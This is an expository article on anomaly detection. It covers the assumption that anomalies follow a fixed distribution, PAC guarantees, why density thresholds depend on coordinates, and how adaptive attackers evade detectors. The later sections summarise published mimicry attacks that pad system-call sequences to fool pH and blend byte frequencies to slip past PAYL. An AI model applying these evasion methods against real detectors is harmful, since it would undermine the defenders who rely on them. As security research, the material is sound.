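# Anomaly detection when an adversary chooses the anomalies

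## What it means for anomalies to have a distribution

Anomaly detection is the task of finding the points in a dataset that came from a different source than the rest. A bank's records hold mostly payments by cardholders and a few by thieves. A weather network transmits mostly true temperatures and a few readings from broken thermometers. Researchers call the ordinary points nominal data and the points produced by some other process anomalies. P denotes the probability distribution of the nominal data, and Q denotes the distribution of the anomalies, assuming for now that they have one.

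An anomaly need not be an outlier, which is a point that is improbable under P, or far from most nominal data, whatever produced it. For example, a thief who buys groceries at the cardholder's usual shop produces an anomaly that is not an outlier. An outlier also need not be an anomaly, as when the cardholder buys a piano. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with cats. If P is the distribution of cats, a dog is an anomaly and a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier. Detectors still mostly look for outliers, because a computer can measure how improbable a point is but has no access to its origin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) calls this the "outliers-as-targets" assumption, meaning that one searches for statistical outliers and hopes that they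 are anomalies.

A detector gives every input an anomaly score, with higher scores for stranger inputs. The operator picks a threshold t, and any input that scores above t raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of nominal inputs that raise an alarm, and delta is the highest false-alarm rate the operator permits. The miss rate is the share of anomalies that don't raise an alarm. Either kind of error is easy to eliminate if the other is ignored. Ruff and colleagues point out that a ball large enough to enclose all the normal data gives no false alarms on that data, and that the difficulty is keeping the miss rate low as well.

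An operator also needs different information to compute each rate. The false-alarm rate depends on P and t, so the operator can score a few thousand nominal points and set t so that a fraction delta of the scores lie above it. The miss rate depends on Q and t, so the operator can't determine it from nominal data alone, however much there is.

How much anyone can learn about Q depends on whether the training data are labelled, clean or contaminated. In labelled data, each point is marked as nominal or anomalous. Clean data contain only nominal points, and the anomalies appear after deployment. Contaminated data mix the two without labels. Dietterich's *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision* places fraud detection in the contaminated setting and gives novel diseases and novel cyber attacks as examples of the clean setting. Labelled anomalies are scarce, and Ruff and colleagues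 warn that the available ones seldom represent everything that could go wrong. They add that truly clean data are also rare.

Anomalies are also rare. Emmott and colleagues give a typical range of 0.01% to 1% of the data, and they cite estimates of one in 100,000 or one in a million for many security applications.

### The assumption and where it is risky

Dietterich, Fern and colleagues (2020), in *Advances in Anomaly Detection*, named the well-defined anomaly distribution (WDAD) assumption, which much of the field takes for granted. It holds that anomalies come from a well-defined probability distribution. Their example of a case that satisfies it is a machine with known, recurring failures. If a bearing wears out in the same way every few months, the vibration readings from past failures are representative of the readings from the next one.

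They call the assumption "often risky" and list three kinds of case. The first is adversarial, and includes fraud, insider threats and cyber security. In the second, anomalies have a diverse set of possible causes, as when a new device fails in ways nobody has seen. In the third, the user's notion of an anomaly changes, as happens when "anomaly" means "interesting point" and the user's interests change.

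Emmott and colleagues had made much the same complaint about particular fields. They argued that studies that trained classifiers on labelled attacks from KDD 99, a widely used 1999 intrusion-detection contest, are invalid because attackers keep changing their strategies. They added that machines always seem to fail in new ways, and that cancer involves many poorly understood mechanisms, so there is no single kind of cancer cell to model.

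Some methods explicitly rely on this assumption. A mixture model treats the data as draws from (1 − a)P + aQ, where a is the fraction of anomalies, and fits both components at once. Dietterich and colleagues recommend it when a is large, say above 5%, and they say it requires WDAD. It also requires enough data to tell the components apart, and P and Q must not overlap much where the data are dense. When a is 1% or less, they recommend outlier detection, which they list as not requiring WDAD. Outlier detection can fail if the anomalies sit among the nominal points, if they cluster tightly enough to form a dense region of their own, or if P has heavy tails, which produce many harmless outliers.

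One can run an outlier detector without WDAD, computing scores and raising alarms with no Q in mind, though even using a rule that alarms at low density involves a tacit assumption about where anomalies fall. Reporting how well the method works does require WDAD. "This detector catches 95% of anomalies" is a claim about a probability, and extending it to future anomalies requires some law that they share with past ones. Ruff and colleagues introduce the anomaly distribution with the words "assume that it exists", and remark that the literature often leaves its assumptions about that distribution implicit although they are critical to the model.

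### Three ways to lack a well-defined distribution

The complaint that anomalies have no well-defined distribution can mean at least three different things, and they call for different remedies.

Q may be fixed but unknown. Nobody has written it down, yet the same law governs last year's anomalies and next year's. Much of what Dietterich files under diverse causes belongs here, because variety alone does not destroy a distribution. If a thousand failure modes recur at steady rates, their mixture is a perfectly good Q. It is just a complicated one, and more data cure the ignorance. Among n sampled anomalies, the share that scores below t settles on the true miss rate, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of n. A failure mode behind one anomaly in 10,000 will probably be absent from a sample of 1,000, but it also moves the miss rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. (Whether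 that one failure is the catastrophic one is a question the miss rate does not address.)

Q may instead change with time. New models of a device bring new faults. Q also changes when a user who was looking for broken sensors starts looking for storms, even if the weather stays the same. When Q changes, a larger archive gives a more precise estimate of an average over past distributions, but that average becomes more out of date as collection continues. Discarding old data keeps the estimate current but leaves a smaller sample. Choosing how much to discard requires knowing how fast Q changes, which the size of the archive does not determine. Past changes do not bound the next one unless something connects them.

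An adversary may instead choose Q in response to the detector. Suppose that payments above 500 euros raise an alarm and thieves find this out. They will charge 490, and if the bank lowers the limit to 400, they will charge 390. Q then depends on which detector the bank deploys, so there is no single Q to estimate. Even with infinitely many records from the 500-euro period, the bank would only know how thieves behaved under that limit, not how they will respond to a new one. The attacker also doesn't have to behave randomly, since repeating one input that scores below t gives a miss rate of 100%.

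In the records alone, this last situation resembles change over time, since both show anomalies in March that differ from those in January. But bearing wear changes the readings independently of how the monitoring software works, whereas an attacker changes the inputs in ways that lower their anomaly scores. A detector that would cope with an accidental change may therefore still fail against an equally large change made by an attacker.

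### What a fixed distribution makes possible

Open category detection shows how much is lost by giving up the assumption. The task is to detect test inputs, called aliens, that belong to categories absent from the training data. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli et al., 2018) gives an example from ecology. Scientists train a classifier to recognise certain insects in freshwater samples so they can track environmental change. New samples always contain some species that were not in the training data, and the classifier mislabels them as species that were. The scientists want an alarm for 95% of the alien insects, but they have no labelled aliens to calibrate on.

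What they do have is a clean collection of known species, an unlabelled contaminated collection, and a reasonable idea of the alien fraction a. That turns out to be enough. Run any detector on both collections. Let F0(t) be the share of nominal points that score at or below t, Fa(t) the same share for aliens, and Fm(t) the share for the contaminated mixture. Because the mixture consists of nominal points and aliens in the proportions 1 − a and a,

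Fm(t) = (1 − a)F0(t) + aFa(t),

and solving for the unknown term gives

Fa(t) = (Fm(t) − (1 − a)F0(t)) / a.

Fa(t) is the miss rate at threshold t, obtained without a single labelled alien.

If a = 0.1, a contaminated collection of 1,000 insects contains about 900 known insects and 100 aliens. At a threshold where F0 = 0.95 and Fm = 0.86, 860 of the 1,000 score at or below the threshold. About 855 of these are known insects (95% of 900), so the other 5 must be aliens. The formula gives the same result, Fa = (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 0.05. The threshold therefore misses 5% of aliens and raises false alarms on 5% of known insects. Because a higher threshold raises fewer false alarms, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues scans the observed scores for the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate within the target.

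The weak point is the division by a. Had the scientists measured Fm as 0.87 instead of 0.86, a slip of about one standard error in a sample of 1,000, the formula would have returned a miss rate of 15%. Errors in Fm grow by a factor of 1/a, and since sampling error falls only with the square root of the sample size, the data requirement grows as 1/a². The theorem makes this exact. Let e be the tolerated excess over the target miss rate and r the tolerated probability that the whole procedure fails. The promise holds if the clean and contaminated collections each contain more than

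n = ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − r))) · (1/e)² · ((2 − a)/a)²

points. This is a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − r over the draw of the samples, the miss rate exceeds its target by no more than e. With both tolerances at 0.05, the formula asks for about 315,000 points in each collection when a is 10%, and about 35 million when a is 1%. At one anomaly in 100,000, the rate that Emmott and colleagues cite for security work, it asks for some 35 trillion.

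These are worst-case figures, and Liu and colleagues found them fairly loose. They tested the method with Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that are isolated after only a few splits. In one experiment, the nominal points came from a nine-dimensional normal distribution, and each alien had three or four randomly chosen coordinates shifted by three standard deviations. There were 210 equally likely kinds of alien, so Q was diverse, but it never changed. With samples of 100 to 10,000 points, detection often fell short of the 95% target when the sample and a were both small, and generally reached it when they were larger.

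On six public datasets, with samples ranging from several hundred to about 13,000 points, the detection rate was very close to 95% in the three domains with the most data. False-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. The guarantee covers only missed anomalies, so a poor detector meets it by raising more false alarms.

An upper bound on the fraction a is enough, provided that aliens do not tend to score lower than nominal points. However, overstating a by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate by 0.01 to 0.336 in these tests, while raising the detection rate by 0.01 to 0.05. In many applications, even an upper bound is unknown. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, therefore compared nine ways to estimate a from the data and judged several of them good enough to use.

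The guarantee depends on the set-up's assumption that the alien distribution is stationary, so future aliens come from the same Q as those in the contaminated collection. The guarantee still holds if the fraction a changes after calibration. If alien insects become five times as common, the threshold still misses 5% of them, because the miss rate is a share of the aliens and the mix of aliens hasn't changed. The guarantee would also hold if attackers attacked more often but kept using the same mix of attacks.

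The guarantee no longer holds if attackers change how they attack. Suppose a bank uses the earlier threshold t, with its 5% miss rate, to detect fraudulent payments. After calibration, the fraudsters learn roughly what raises an alarm and reshape their payments until half of them score below t, so the miss rate is now 50%. The formula still returns 5% because the bank's two collections haven't changed, and that figure is still correct for the payments in them. The false-alarm rate depends on P alone, so it doesn't change either, and an operator who watches only that rate won't notice the problem. The bank could detect the change with a fresh contaminated sample. At the same a, Fm would rise to 0.905 and the formula would give 0.5. The bank could then lower the threshold, but the new sample shows only how fraudsters responded to the old threshold, and the bank wants a guarantee that covers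 their response to the new one.

Liu and colleagues write that a PAC-style guarantee on detection presupposes a well-defined alien distribution. They consider this assumption suitable for the insect survey but not for adversarial settings, where "some other form of safety guarantee needs to be formulated". Their experiments point to a further difficulty with fraud, which they name as an application where the proportion of aliens, a, may be very small and the contaminated sample must therefore be very large. Collecting a large sample usually takes a long time, during which fraudsters can change what they do.

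## What a density threshold assumes about anomalies

The usual outlier detector estimates p(x), the probability density of the nominal data at the input x, and raises an alarm when p(x) is below a cut-off c. Density is probability per unit of volume. For example, if 2% of payments lie between 100 and 104 euros, the average density in that range is 0.5% per euro. If the anomaly score is −log p(x), the density is below c exactly when the score is above t = −log c.

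The inputs that raise no alarm form a density level set, {x : p(x) ≥ c}. The operator sets the threshold c from nominal data. For a standard normal distribution and a false alarm rate of 5%, the level set runs from −1.96 to 1.96.

Le Lan and Dinh point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021) that infinitely many other regions also contain 95% of the nominal data. With the same normal distribution, an operator could raise alarms only above 1.64, or only between −0.063 and 0.063, where the data are densest. Both rules have the same false-alarm rate as the density threshold. The level set is the smallest such region, and Ruff and colleagues define it as the region of least volume that has probability at least 1 − delta under P. But a larger region doesn't necessarily make theft easier to hide, so it isn't obvious why a detector should keep the region small.

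### The premise behind the rule

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out which test catches the most anomalies at a given false-alarm rate when the tester knows both distributions. If q(x) is the density of Q, the best test raises an alarm where the ratio q(x)/p(x) is above a constant. The tester picks the constant that makes the false-alarm rate equal delta.

Per unit of volume, raising alarms in a small region around x adds p(x) in false alarms and catches q(x) in anomalies. The tester therefore starts where q(x)/p(x) is highest and works downwards until the false alarms add up to delta. Any other plan with the same false alarm total replaces some of these regions with regions that catch fewer anomalies per false alarm.

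If anomalies are uniform over a data space of volume V, then q(x) = 1/V everywhere. The ratio q(x)/p(x) becomes 1/(V·p(x)), which is large exactly where p(x) is small, so the best test is a density threshold. Uniformity is also why volume matters, because the miss rate is then the volume of the no-alarm region divided by V.

The following invented figures show what happens when anomalies are not uniformly distributed. The bands are equally wide, so each band's share of the nominal data is proportional to its density.

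| Payment in euros | Nominal payments | Anomalies, spread evenly | Anomalies, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 70% | 20% | 5% |
| 200–400 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 400–600 | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 600–800 | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| 800–1,000 | 1% | 20% | 5% |

With delta at 5%, the density rule raises alarms in the top two bands. It catches 40% of the evenly spread anomalies, and no other choice of bands within that limit catches more. But it catches only 10% of the clustered ones. Raising alarms between 400 and 600 euros instead would catch 80% of them, also with 5% false alarms.

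The density rule is best whenever q(x)/p(x) rises as p(x) falls, which includes uniform anomalies but isn't limited to them. For example, if P is a normal distribution and Q is a wider normal distribution with the same centre, the ratio grows steadily with distance from the centre. The rule is no longer guaranteed to be best when anomalies cluster where nominal data are fairly common.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, derive the same connection from classification. They compute the density of the data against a reference measure, which is a notion of volume that the analyst chooses, here itself a probability distribution. Suppose the analyst draws artificial points from the reference measure and mixes them with real data, so that a fraction s of the mixture is real. By Bayes' rule, a point at x is real with probability

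s·p(x) / (s·p(x) + 1 − s),

which is above one half exactly when p(x) > (1 − s)/s. The best classifier for telling real points from artificial ones therefore recovers a density level set. With four real points for every artificial one, s is 0.8 and the cut-off is 0.25.

This result justifies the common trick of inventing anomalies and training an ordinary classifier on them. It also gives analysts a classification error they can estimate from a test sample, whereas Steinwart and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate, with guaranteed accuracy, how far a learned region is from the true level set. But the classification error counts how many artificial points get past the detector, and is only as informative as the choice of reference measure. Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour density estimates all use a uniform reference measure, usually without mention.

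The uniform premise is implausible for photographs, because an image with uniformly random pixels looks like television static, while the anomalies a detector meets are mostly other photographs. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary classifiers to separate one class of image from random photographs. They then tested the classifiers on other classes that were absent from the random photographs. On 30 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the best classifier reached an AUC of 97.7%, compared with 85.7% for the previous best method. AUC is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random nominal point. Just 64 random photographs were enough to beat the earlier methods.

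Blurring those 64 photographs made performance drop quickly, which means much of the useful information was in fine detail. The experiment suggests that even a rough sample of plausible anomalies can be a better guide than uniform noise. However, the test anomalies came from fixed classes, and nobody chose images to get past the classifier.

### What holds without an anomaly distribution

Dietterich and colleagues list outlier detection as not requiring the WDAD assumption. Ruff and colleagues write that two standard detectors, kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine, implicitly assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed. These statements concern different claims about a detector, so they do not contradict each other.

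The false-alarm rate depends only on P, so as long as P stays the same, an operator can promise to keep that rate at delta without assuming anything about Q. The miss rate depends on Q, and so does any claim that one detector is better than another at the same delta. In the table above, the density rule has a 5% false-alarm rate in both cases, but it detects 40% of anomalies in one and 10% in the other.

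Choosing the region more cleverly doesn't remove the problem, because any detector that doesn't flag every input misses all the anomalies if they come only from inputs it doesn't flag. Le Lan and Dinh cite a similar result, that no test does better than chance at separating a known distribution from an unspecified outlier distribution. Liu and colleagues noted in 2018 that no algorithm guaranteed detection of unseen categories under general assumptions.

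Dietterich and colleagues require, for outlier detection, that anomalies neither sit among the nominal points nor cluster tightly. These conditions are weaker than WDAD because they restrict only where anomalies fall, so anomalies could meet them while following a different distribution every week. Knowing that anomalies mostly fall outside the dense region is a reason to use the detector, but it isn't enough to calculate the miss rate. A defender can also reject low-density inputs as a precaution against the worst case, a game-theoretic argument that doesn't require anomalies to be uniform.

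### Density depends on the coordinates

Whether a distribution is uniform depends on the scale. Suppose payments follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 euros, and let x be the amount in hundreds of euros, so that p(x) = e^(−x). An analyst could just as well record log x, as people often do with money. Taking logarithms lowers the density at small amounts, where it spreads the same payments over more of the axis, and raises it at large amounts, where it squeezes them into less. In general, if z = f(x), the density of z is p(x) divided by the absolute slope of f at x. The slope of log x is 1/x, so the density of log x is x·e^(−x).

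| Payment | x | Density in x | Density in log x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 euro | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 100 euros | 1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 400 euros | 4 | 0.018 | 0.073 |

The one-euro payment is the most normal of the three when amounts are measured in euros and the most anomalous when they are measured in logarithms. With delta at 5%, the detector that works in euros raises an alarm above 300 euros, and the detector that works in logarithms raises one below about 4 euros and above about 476. Both use the exact density and have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. A thief who tests a stolen card with a one-euro payment sets off only the logarithmic detector, and a thief who spends 400 euros sets off only the euro detector.

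They differ in the distribution Q that each tacitly assumes for anomalies. Anomalies that are uniform in euros fall between 1 and 2 euros as often as between 400 and 401, while anomalies that are uniform in log euros fall between 1 and 2 euros as often as between 200 and 400. Choosing the coordinate therefore means choosing where to expect anomalies, and no amount of data on nominal payments can show which choice is right.

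Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can make the density at each point equal any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, however badly that score ranks the inputs. In one dimension, the new coordinate z has slope p(x)/s(x) at x, where p(x) is the original density. The density of z is then p(x) divided by p(x)/s(x), which is s(x). In many dimensions, changing one coordinate this way is enough. Setting s(x) = 1 makes the data uniform, and then a density threshold can't rank the points at all.

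Some methods try to avoid the problem by learning a representation in which nominal data follow a standard distribution, such as the normal. A second theorem shows that this fails in two or more dimensions. For any two points, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. It does so by rotating a small neighbourhood that contains both points and leaving everything outside it fixed. Two analysts could therefore represent the same objects with normally distributed data and still disagree about which of two objects is the outlier.

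Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely distort their features on purpose to defeat a detector. But ordinary data already come from transformations chosen without anomalies in mind, such as tuning a camera sensor or downsampling an image. In one of their examples, nearly all pixels are shades of black, spread over a colour cube ten units on a side. About one in a thousand is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels all lie in a cube one unit on a side, so their density is 0.001. The black pixels have the same density because they are a thousand times as numerous but are spread over a thousand times the volume. The grey pixels have a density of 0.0001, so a density threshold flags them but not the white pixels, which stand out to the eye.

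Categorical data have probabilities instead of densities, so stretching an axis doesn't affect them. But the choice of categories creates the same difficulty, since splitting one kind of shop into ten makes each one look rare.

### Whether a detector should ignore coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh draw from these results the principle that an anomaly detector with unlimited data and computing capacity should flag the same objects after any continuous, reversible change of coordinates. Such a change keeps all the information about the underlying object. For example, a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent when its amount is recorded as a logarithm instead of in euros. Classification already meets this standard, because changing the coordinates of a perfect classifier yields another perfect classifier.

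appliedAI TransferLab objects that the principle is too strong for a method that learns from nominal data alone, and supports this with a story about particles. Scientists know that the state of a particle is spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high. They want to find that interval. Their instrument can't read the state of a particle, only compare two particles, so for each particle they record the fraction of others with a lower state. That fraction is uniform between 0 and 1 wherever the interval lies, so their records contain no information about it. This is nobody's fault and no algorithm could do better. But the recorded fraction is a continuous, reversible function of the state. A method that obeys the principle must therefore give an equally useless answer when the scientists obtain a better instrument and can read the states directly,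 even though a simple histogram would then reveal the interval.

In one dimension, the only methods that survive fix a set of percentiles in advance, such as "the top 5%", and then look up the corresponding values. The objection is correct as far as it goes. Coordinates can carry information about what counts as strange, and a method that has only nominal data shouldn't discard it.

But someone still has to specify the information. Le Lan and Dinh recommend scoring inputs by a density ratio, p(x)/r(x), where r is the density of a background distribution that represents the anomalies. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same slope, so their ratio stays the same. This satisfies the principle and avoids the problem in the particle story, because the method receives r as well as the nominal data. If the scientists take r to be uniform over the true states, the ratio is low in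 the right interval, and it stays low when they convert both distributions to recorded fractions.

Ratios and mixture models require an explicit guess about the anomalies. TransferLab accepts them as a frame of reference but doubts that practitioners can often specify them, since they may have no anomalies to learn from and may not know how their features came about. It notes that analysts then usually return to a density threshold and assume that anomalies are rare, diffuse and mostly separate from the nominal data. Whether anomalies are diffuse again depends on the coordinates. The two sides disagree about the principle, but neither shows how to derive a justified alarm region from P alone.

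### Image models that preferred foreign images

A failure in practice prompted much of this theory. Deep generative models are neural networks that learn a distribution well enough to produce new samples from it. Several kinds can also compute p(x), which researchers call the likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. A density threshold would have passed the house numbers and flagged the CIFAR-10 photographs. For one simplified type of model, the analysis showed that the effect would persist whatever parameter values the model learned. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images instead of their content.

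One explanation comes from high-dimensional geometry. Suppose nominal data have 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard normal distribution. The squared length of a nominal point is then close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Suppose foreign points follow the same distribution but with each coordinate halved, so their squared length is close to 250. The nominal log-density is a constant minus half the squared length, so it is about 375 higher at a typical foreign point than at a typical nominal point. The foreign points lie near the peak of the density, where nominal points almost never fall because the region has so little volume.

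A typicality test repairs this by raising an alarm when the log-density is far from its average in either direction. It works in this example, since a squared length of 250 is about 17 standard deviations below average. But treating the centre of a normal distribution as strange requires a judgement that length is the feature that matters. As appliedAI TransferLab observes, a small ball at the centre has more probability than an equally small ball anywhere else. An analyst who used length as the coordinate would get the same result from an ordinary density threshold. Le Lan and Dinh show that the typicality test also depends on coordinates, since every point passes it once a transformation has made the data uniform.

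Others blame the complexity of the inputs. A likelihood corresponds to a code length, and an image with large smooth areas needs few bits under almost any sensible code, whatever images the model has learned from. The natural correction is to subtract the number of bits that a general-purpose image compressor needs from the model's code length. This amounts to using a density ratio, with the compressor's implicit distribution as the background. Le Lan and Dinh list it beside two similar proposals, in which the background is the nominal distribution blurred with noise or a broader distribution that contains the nominal one. All three replace the uniform Q with a more carefully chosen distribution, and they will fail if the real anomalies don't look like samples from it.

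Estimation error is a third candidate. If animals and house numbers never overlap, the true density of the animal photographs is zero at every house number, and a model that assigns it a high value is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes the two distributions overlap. The true density is then positive everywhere and could in principle be high in the wrong places. The result about the simplified models doesn't decide between these views, because it shows that more training wouldn't have helped those models, but the whole family of models could still be a bad fit.

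The image models of 2018 are long out of date, and their scores are of historical interest. How much of a given failure comes from estimation error depends on the network and the pair of datasets, so better networks can change the answer. The theorems on the dependence on coordinates concern exact densities, so they apply to any model, however accurate. The 2018 paper noted that other metrics and modified training could already detect foreign inputs, so its warning was against relying on the likelihood alone.

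### Stating the reference measure

Rare-pattern detection still assumes that anomalies are improbable, but it requires the analyst to specify a reference distribution, U, against which to judge this. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2016), in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, begin with a collection of patterns, each of which is a region of the data space, such as "payments under 4 euros". For each pattern h, they compare P(h), the probability that a data point falls in it, with U(h), the same probability under U. The detector flags a point if it falls in any pattern whose ratio P(h)/U(h) is at or below a cut-off c. They suggest a uniform U for bounded data and something like a normal distribution otherwise.

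In the exponential example, about 3.9% of payments are under 4 euros. If U is uniform in euros from 0 to 1,000, then U(h) is 0.4% and the pattern is roughly ten times as common as chance. If U is uniform in log euros from one cent to 1,000 euros, then U(h) is 52% and the pattern is about 13 times rarer than chance. The two answers conflict, as the two density detectors did, but the assumption behind each is now explicit, so a fraud investigator can dispute it.

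Working with regions also reduces the amount of data needed. In d dimensions, the squared error of a standard density estimate shrinks like N^(−4/(4+d)), where N is the sample size. Cutting the error by a factor of ten takes about 18 times as much data in one dimension and about 30 trillion times as much in 50. The probability of a region is just a proportion, which is far easier to estimate. For a finite collection of |H| patterns, Siddiqui and colleagues prove that

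N ≥ (2 / (e²·u²)) · ln(2|H| / r)

data points are enough, where e is a margin of tolerance around the cut-off, u is the smallest U(h) in the collection, and r is the tolerated probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − r, the detector then raises an alarm at every point in a pattern with a ratio of c or less, and at no point whose patterns all have ratios above c + e. With 1,000 patterns, e at 0.5 and r at 5%, the formula asks for about 8,500 points when u is 0.1 and about 850,000 when u is 0.01. Fine-grained patterns are expensive, but the dimension of the data doesn't appear in the formula.

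The theorem holds for any P, including one contaminated with anomalies, and does not require Q. It guarantees the detection of points in rare patterns. Whether those points are frauds or faults depends on whether the analyst's patterns and U fit the application, and the experiments show that this fit can matter a great deal. Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with 9 to 50 features. Performance levelled off at around 1,000 training points, even with 50 features, and the method was competitive with Isolation Forest. On Covertype, a dataset about forest cover, patterns that test a single feature eventually did better than more complex ones. On Shuttle, a variant that averaged the ratios over all of a point's patterns got steadily worse as the training sample grew. Their explanation is that larger samples gave more accurate estimates of how rare each pattern was,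 but average rarity was a poor guide to which points in that dataset were anomalies.

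## How attackers adapt to a detector

The thieves who kept their payments just under the bank's limit were solving an optimisation problem. The defender first deploys a scoring rule and a threshold t. The attacker then learns something about them, perhaps from a copy of the software or from watching which inputs get through. The attack set contains every input the attacker can use, and the attacker picks the most profitable one that scores below t.

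If g(x) is the attacker's gain from input x, the attacker's problem is to

maximise g(x) over all x in the attack set with score(x) ≤ t.

The solution depends on t, so Q is a function of the detector. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) models this as a game in which an adversary chooses Q knowing P, the detector's rule, or both. Attackers can also corrupt the detector's training data, but adapting Q to the detector works even if the detector models P perfectly.

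A miss rate measured on past attacks goes out of date once the detector is in use, because attackers then have a reason to stop using those attacks.

### A threshold that catches nothing

Suppose nominal data follow a standard normal distribution and the detector flags any value above 2.576 or below −2.576, for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Past attacks follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. An attack escapes only if it falls more than 2.4 standard deviations below the average attack, so the detector catches 99.2% of them.

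Suppose also that x is the amount an attacker tries to steal, and that an alarm stops the theft. Attackers who carry on as before earn about 0.017 per attempt, because most attempts fail and the few that succeed are small. An attacker who knows the threshold sends 2.57 every time, never sets off an alarm, and earns 2.57 per attempt, about 150 times as much.

Without a detector, the average theft would have been 5, so the threshold cuts the loss per theft by about half even though it detects no thefts. An operator who judged the detector by its alarms would find that all of them were false and might switch it off, and the average theft would go back up to 5.

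Lowering the threshold to catch the recent thefts gains little. A threshold of 2.5 would catch every theft of 2.57, but the attacker would switch to thefts of 2.49, which are only 3% smaller.

Detection rates on old attacks are also a poor guide to where the threshold should be:

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Share of old attacks caught | Adapted attacker's gain, as a share of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
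| 0.1% | 3.291 | 95.6% | 66% |
| 1% | 2.576 | 99.2% | 51% |
| 5% | 1.960 | 99.9% | 39% |
| 20% | 1.282 | 99.99% | 26% |

Allowing 5% false alarms instead of 1% reduces the adapted attacker's gain by about a quarter. The detection rate on old attacks barely reflects this benefit, because the detector already catches nearly all of them at 1%. Whether the benefit justifies five times as many false alarms depends on what thefts and false alarms cost.

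The threshold limits the harm here only because larger thefts get higher scores. It does not restrict an attacker who can do the same damage with an input that looks completely ordinary. The limit also applies to each input separately. Two thefts of 2.57 yield more than one theft of 5, so a patient attacker loses little unless something else restricts the number of attempts.

### Imitating normal programs and normal traffic

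Research on intrusion detection has documented attacks that do their damage at a low anomaly score. A running program makes requests to the operating system, called system calls, to do things such as open a file or send data. The research detector pH learns which sequences of six system calls a program makes in normal use. When the program makes unfamiliar sequences, pH raises an alarm and slows the program down.

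Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, treated evading the detector pH as a search problem. They compared the set of all system call sequences that pH accepts without a mismatch with the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's aim, including those padded with calls that have no useful effect. If the two sets overlap, a computer can find an attack that pH won't detect, which they called a mimicry attack. The second set is large because nearly every system call can serve as padding. pH also ignored each call's arguments, so it couldn't distinguish opening the password file from opening any other file.

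They trained pH on two days of file downloads from a server program and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that program. Their first search found no silent version of this attack, because three of the calls it needed never occurred in normal use. They then revised the attack to add a hidden administrator account instead of opening an interactive session on the machine. This time the search found a sequence of more than 130 calls that produced no mismatches. Eight of the calls carried out the attack, and the rest were padding. The work took a few hours.

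The sequence would have passed at any setting of pH's alarm threshold, so tightening the threshold would not have limited the harm, unlike in the example with thefts. The attacker did still have to give up the interactive session to avoid detection. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence with a stricter detector related to pH, which used the same records of normal behaviour, but they never ran it as a live attack. They tested one attack on one program with one detector, and they say this shows that there is a risk but not how large it is.

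Detectors that monitor network traffic have the same weakness. PAYL, for example, records how often each byte value, or each pair of neighbouring bytes, appears in normal packets of a given length. Malicious code usually contains bytes that are rare in web traffic. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, studied attacks that encode this code in common bytes and then add padding until the frequencies match the normal profile.

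They proved that finding the best possible match is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This gives the defender little protection, because an attacker can use any match that scores below the threshold. Against the single-byte version of PAYL, commercial optimisation software took 6.5 seconds on average to come within 0.2% of the best encoding. Against the version that counts byte pairs, a simple trial-and-improvement method took about ten minutes. Both versions, set to a 1% false-alarm rate, missed the resulting attacks.

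PAYL built its profile from 14 days of web traffic. The attacker in these tests didn't have that profile and estimated one from part of one further day. The more detailed version of PAYL, which counts pairs of bytes, was somewhat harder to evade. The smallest attack that got past it took up 2,190 bytes, compared with 1,460 bytes for the single-byte version.

### A sequence detector from 2026

Modern detectors model sequences far better than pH did. *WADE* (Campestrini, Zanero and Kirda, 2026) describes a detector for WebAssembly, a format that lets web browsers run compiled programs at high speed. A neural network learns to predict which function a program will call next. The anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the actual call, so it is a density score for each call. On 67 vulnerable programs, WADE caught every attack, with a false-alarm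 rate of 0.42%.

The programs are less varied than one would expect from their number, because a language model wrote 60 of them as variants of six originals. The attacks were working exploits, but nobody had adapted them to WADE. The perfect detection rate is therefore evidence only about attackers who ignore the detector, not about those who imitate normal sequences. Campestrini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate adaptive adversaries, and that an attack would evade detection if it used only function-to-function transitions that the network saw in training.

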